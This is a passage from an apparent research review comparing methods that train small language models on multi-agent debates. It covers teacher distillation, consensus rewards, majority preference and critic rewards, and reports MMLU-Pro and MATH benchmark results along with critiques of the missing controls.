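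Training has two stages. The student first learns to imitate the correct responses, with only the question in its prompt. It then trains on the pairs with direct preference optimization, a method that makes preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(chosen now ÷ chosen before) − log(rejected now ÷ rejected before)])

"Chosen" and "rejected" are the probabilities the student gives to the correct and incorrect responses. "Before" refers to the student at the end of the first stage. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in the ratios. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the student becomes twice as likely to give the correct response and half as likely to give the incorrect one, the loss falls to 0.22 with β at 1.

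### Results against plain distillation

Zhou and colleagues tested the student on its own on three subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer options, and on MATH, a set of competition math problems.

| Mistral's training | Computer science | Physics | Biology | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 18.5% | 49.0% | 8.0% | 24.0% |
| Imitating Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25.9% | 24.9% | 60.7% | 15.9% | 31.8% |
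| Imitating GPT-4o | 27.8% | 28.6% | 62.3% | 16.9% | 33.9% |
| Imitating Claude 3.5 | 30.7% | 30.8% | 62.8% | 16.6% | 35.2% |
| Debates, first stage only | 32.7% | 29.2% | 64.4% | 17.6% | 36.0% |
| Debates, both stages | 33.2% | 34.8% | 67.4% | 17.3% | 38.2% |

The full method raised the average by 14.2 points, while imitating Claude alone raised it by 11.2. Plain distillation therefore gives about four fifths of the benefit, and the debates add at most three points. Some of that gain may come from having three teachers instead of one. To test this, the comparison would need a student trained on answers that all three teachers wrote independently, which it doesn't include. It does include MAGDI, an earlier method that trains on debates among the teachers without the student, but MAGDI is a weak baseline because it averaged only 27.2%, less than imitating any single teacher.

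The tests are also small. The percentages are consistent with tests of 205 questions in computer science and 325 in physics. At those sizes, the lead over imitating Claude is five questions in computer science and 13 in physics.

Some evidence suggests that the feedback itself was useful. When the trained student criticised its own physics answers as if it were a teacher and then revised them, its accuracy rose from 34.8% to 37.5%. A student whose training data contained no reflections or feedback reached only 31.1% after the same step. But its accuracy before that step isn't reported, so it may have been worse at physics from the start rather than worse at correcting itself.

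Llama-3.1-8B, which was stronger than Mistral at mathematics, gained less from training on the same debates, rising from 45.8% to 48.0% on MATH. The debates addressed Mistral's mistakes, which Llama may not have shared. Even before this training, Llama scored well over twice as high as Mistral did after both stages, so the choice of small model mattered far more for mathematics than the training did.

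### The same idea without a teacher

*DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025) uses neither a teacher nor an answer key. Several agents debate a question, and the answer they settle on becomes the training target, whether or not it is right. Each agent is prompted to look for errors in its own answer, criticise two other solutions, and change its answer only if it can add a new step of reasoning. On GSM-Plus, a harder version of GSM8K, this prompt cut the rate at which agents adopted a wrong answer without new reasoning from 0.28 to 0.13.

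The student then trains by reinforcement learning. It writes several solutions to each question, and a formula scores them:

reward = 2 if the answer matches the consensus + 0.5 if the format is correct + up to 0.5 for brevity

Six open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters averaged 57.6% on GSM-Plus before training. Without training, debate among three agents raised the average to 64.1%. After training, the models averaged 66.5% when each answered alone in one response. Training thus raised the average by 8.92 points, compared with about 6.5 for debate, so a single trained model kept the benefit of debate and improved on it slightly.

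The trained models did better than the debates that supplied their targets, much as a strong model can outperform the weak labeller it learned from. A second cycle of debate and training added almost nothing, and the smallest model lost 2.8 points. This is consistent with the method making a model's existing ability more reliable, because reliability can improve only so far.

Some of the gain may not depend on debate, because the training set included questions on which the agents had agreed immediately. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the questions that led to a debate, three of the models scored 4.4 points lower on average, though they also had fewer training examples. Training on GSM8K instead of GSM-Plus also raised GSM-Plus accuracy for all six models, by one to nine points, so not all of the gain was specific to GSM-Plus.

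### What the teacher contributes

If a student can gain nine points without a stronger model, a gain after training on debates isn't enough to show transfer. Some of Mistral's 14 points might also have come from making better use of what it already knew. Testing this would require a same-model control, with Mistral trained in the same way on debates among its own copies, but neither study included one.

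Imitating a stronger teacher can be compared indirectly with imitating debate answers. Mistral gained 8 to 11 points on average by imitating a single stronger teacher. When Srivastava and colleagues had three models imitate the answers from their own debates, one gained 5.3 points and the other two lost 3.4 and 0.7. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for four small models on three mathematics benchmarks. When a model imitated the majority's responses from debates among its own copies, its solo accuracy fell by about one point on average. Using an answer key to select the correct responses didn't help much either. Of eight combinations of model and benchmark, one showed a loss of 18 points, and the rest ranged from a loss of three points to a gain of four.

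This comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but it suggests that most of Mistral's gain came from its teachers. A student model learns little from imitating text it could have written itself. Methods without a teacher work better when they compare the model's good and bad attempts. Doing so can make good attempts more frequent, but it can't add facts or techniques that appear in none of the attempts.

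### Learning to read other agents' answers

Training can also make a model a better receiver, as it can teach a small software agent to follow an expert's advice. Samanta and colleagues had three copies of a model debate, with one round of revision. They then trained the model to prefer final responses that agreed with the majority over those that didn't. The training prompts included the other copies' earlier responses in one version and only the question in the other. The table shows the results for Llama-8B on MATH.

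| | Before training | Trained without peers' responses | Trained with peers' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average copy, first answer | 22.9% | 49.9% | 46.4% |
| Average copy, after reading the others | 22.5% | 51.5% | 57.8% |
| Final vote | 32.8% | 57.2% | 60.8% |

Seeing peers' responses in training raised the accuracy of the final vote from 57.2% to 60.8%. The effect was clearer for individual copies, which gained 11.4 points from reading each other's responses after this training, compared with 1.6 points after training without peers' responses. The copies became better at using each other's responses, though slightly worse at answering alone.

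This was the best of eight cases, which covered four models and two benchmarks. Across all eight, the average benefit of reading rose from 3.4 to 6.2 points, and the final vote improved by about one point. The vote improved in six cases and got worse in the two with Qwen-2B, the smallest model.

Most of the rise from 32.8% came from the models learning to be brief. Samanta and colleagues compressed the models to save memory and cut every response off after 256 tokens, so many solutions ended before they reached an answer. With training, the share of Qwen-2B's GSM8K responses with no readable answer fell from 13.8% to 0.6%. Llama-8B's solo score after training was about the same as the score Zhou and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH with no training. However, Samanta and colleagues report that improvements persist without the length limit or the compression, so brevity doesn't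 explain all of the rise.

The copies may also have learned to side with the majority. The preferred response was always the majority's, and a copy that can see the other answers can often guess what the majority will be. Siding with the majority does little harm among equally capable models, but it could be harmful in panels with only one stronger peer, like those Nilayam and colleagues studied.

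### Rewarding the right answer instead of the common one

*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using an answer key. The model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem. A program picks one attempt with the most common answer and one with the second most common, puts them in random order, and prompts the model to resolve the disagreement. The model receives a reward if its new answer is correct, and it also trains on its original attempts. Because the model sees each answer only once, it can't succeed by picking the more common one.

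Their theory extends the one by Choi and colleagues, in which agents only count answers and their expected belief never changes. Here, an agent also adds numbers of its own after examining the arguments:

expected belief after = belief before + δ ÷ (*S* + *m* + *n*)

*S* is the sum of the agent's numbers, *m* is the total its examination adds, and *n* is the number of answers it reads. The advantage δ is the amount the examination adds to the right answer, minus the amount it would have added if it had divided *m* according to the agent's current belief. Training is meant to make δ positive. For example, an agent has a 3 for the right answer and a 2 for the wrong one, and it reads five answers from agents with the same belief. Its examination adds 4 to the right answer and 1 to the wrong one. Dividing those 5 according to its 60% belief would have added only 3 to the right answer, so δ is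 1, and the expected belief rises by 1/15, to about 67%.

The table compares this training with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same kind of problems. Each group has five agents, and the scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Group | Ordinary training: vote → after debate | Debate training: vote → after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Five Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8% → 33.6% | 34.1% → 35.8% |
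| Five Qwen3-4B | 52.8% → 52.9% | 54.2% → 57.7% |
| Five Qwen3-8B | 54.2% → 53.6% | 56.7% → 61.6% |
| Three Qwen3-4B, two Qwen2.5-3B | 49.9% → 52.4% | 50.4% → 55.4% |

For Qwen3-8B, debate training raised the final score by 8.0 points. Better first answers account for 2.5 of those points, and better use of the debate accounts for the other 5.5. Extra computation doesn't seem to be the reason debate training helps, since Qwen3-4B still reached 55.8% when Liu and colleagues stopped its debate training after 125 of the 200 steps.

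The training also seems to have made the agents more selective about changing their answers. For Qwen3-4B, the share of answers that went from wrong to right during debate rose from 5.3% to 9.4%, while the share that went from right to wrong fell from 3.3% to 2.2%. Most of the prompts that Hussain and Nielbo tested could improve one of these rates only by worsening the other. But the skill may be narrow. On four tests of common sense, medicine and human preferences, debate changed the trained model's accuracy by only 0.2 points, whereas it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points after ordinary training.

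The mixed group comes closest to transfer between unequal models, and its benefit from debate rose from 2.5 to 5.0 points. But the scores are for the group's vote, which the three stronger Qwen3-4B agents could win without the two weaker Qwen2.5-3B agents learning anything. Five trained copies of Qwen3-4B scored 57.7%, higher than the mixed group. Separate scores for the Qwen2.5-3B agents would show whether they had become better at accepting the stronger model's right answers.

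### Critics that earn more for correcting mistakes

Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, divided the work between two kinds of agent. Three "generators" answer a question, and three "critics" read their answers and write new ones. All six started as the same model with 1.5 billion weights. The critics' training signal depends on how many generators were right:

signal = 2 × (1 if the critic is right, otherwise 0, minus the share of generators that were right) + a small bonus or penalty for length

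If one of the three generators was right, a correct critic gets about 1.33 before the adjustment for length, and an incorrect one gets −0.67. If all three were right, a correct critic gets 0 and an incorrect one gets −2. A critic therefore gains most by correcting a mistake and loses most by giving a wrong answer when all the generators were right.

Across five mathematics benchmarks, the critics' average accuracy was 41.9%, compared with 39.9% when untrained copies filled all six roles. A trained generator working alone scored 36.7%, compared with 36.1% for the untrained model, so most of the small improvement appeared only when agents read each other's answers. The special signal may not have caused the improvement, because critics trained without it scored 41.1%, which is within the noise of the 41.9% result.

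The group of models writes nearly 34,000 tokens per question, and Pulici and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't compared the method with voting that uses the same number of tokens. Voting often performs as well as debate among copies of one model, so that comparison could show there is no practical reason to use the method.

### Which gains came from a stronger model

| Training method | Who wrote the messages | What decided which answers to reward | Most likely source of the gain |
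|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Three stronger teachers and the student | Answer key | Mostly transfer from the teachers |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Agents with no designated teacher | The agents' consensus | Better use of the model's own ability |
| Samanta and colleagues | Copies of the model | The majority after debate | Shorter solutions and better use of peers' answers |
| Liu and colleagues | The model itself | Answer key | Better first answers and better choices between them |
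| Pulici and colleagues | Copies of the model | Answer key | Mainly better use of the generators' answers |

Only Zhou and colleagues show a weak model gaining from a stronger one, and their student no longer needs messages when it answers. The last three methods teach a model to use messages, but almost always from equally capable models. The obvious next experiment is to train a weak model to examine a stronger peer's solutions, including wrong ones, and then measure its answers with and without that peer. If its score rose only with the peer present, that would suggest it had learned to make better use of the peer's messages. A higher score in both conditions would suggest that it had also learned to solve the problems.
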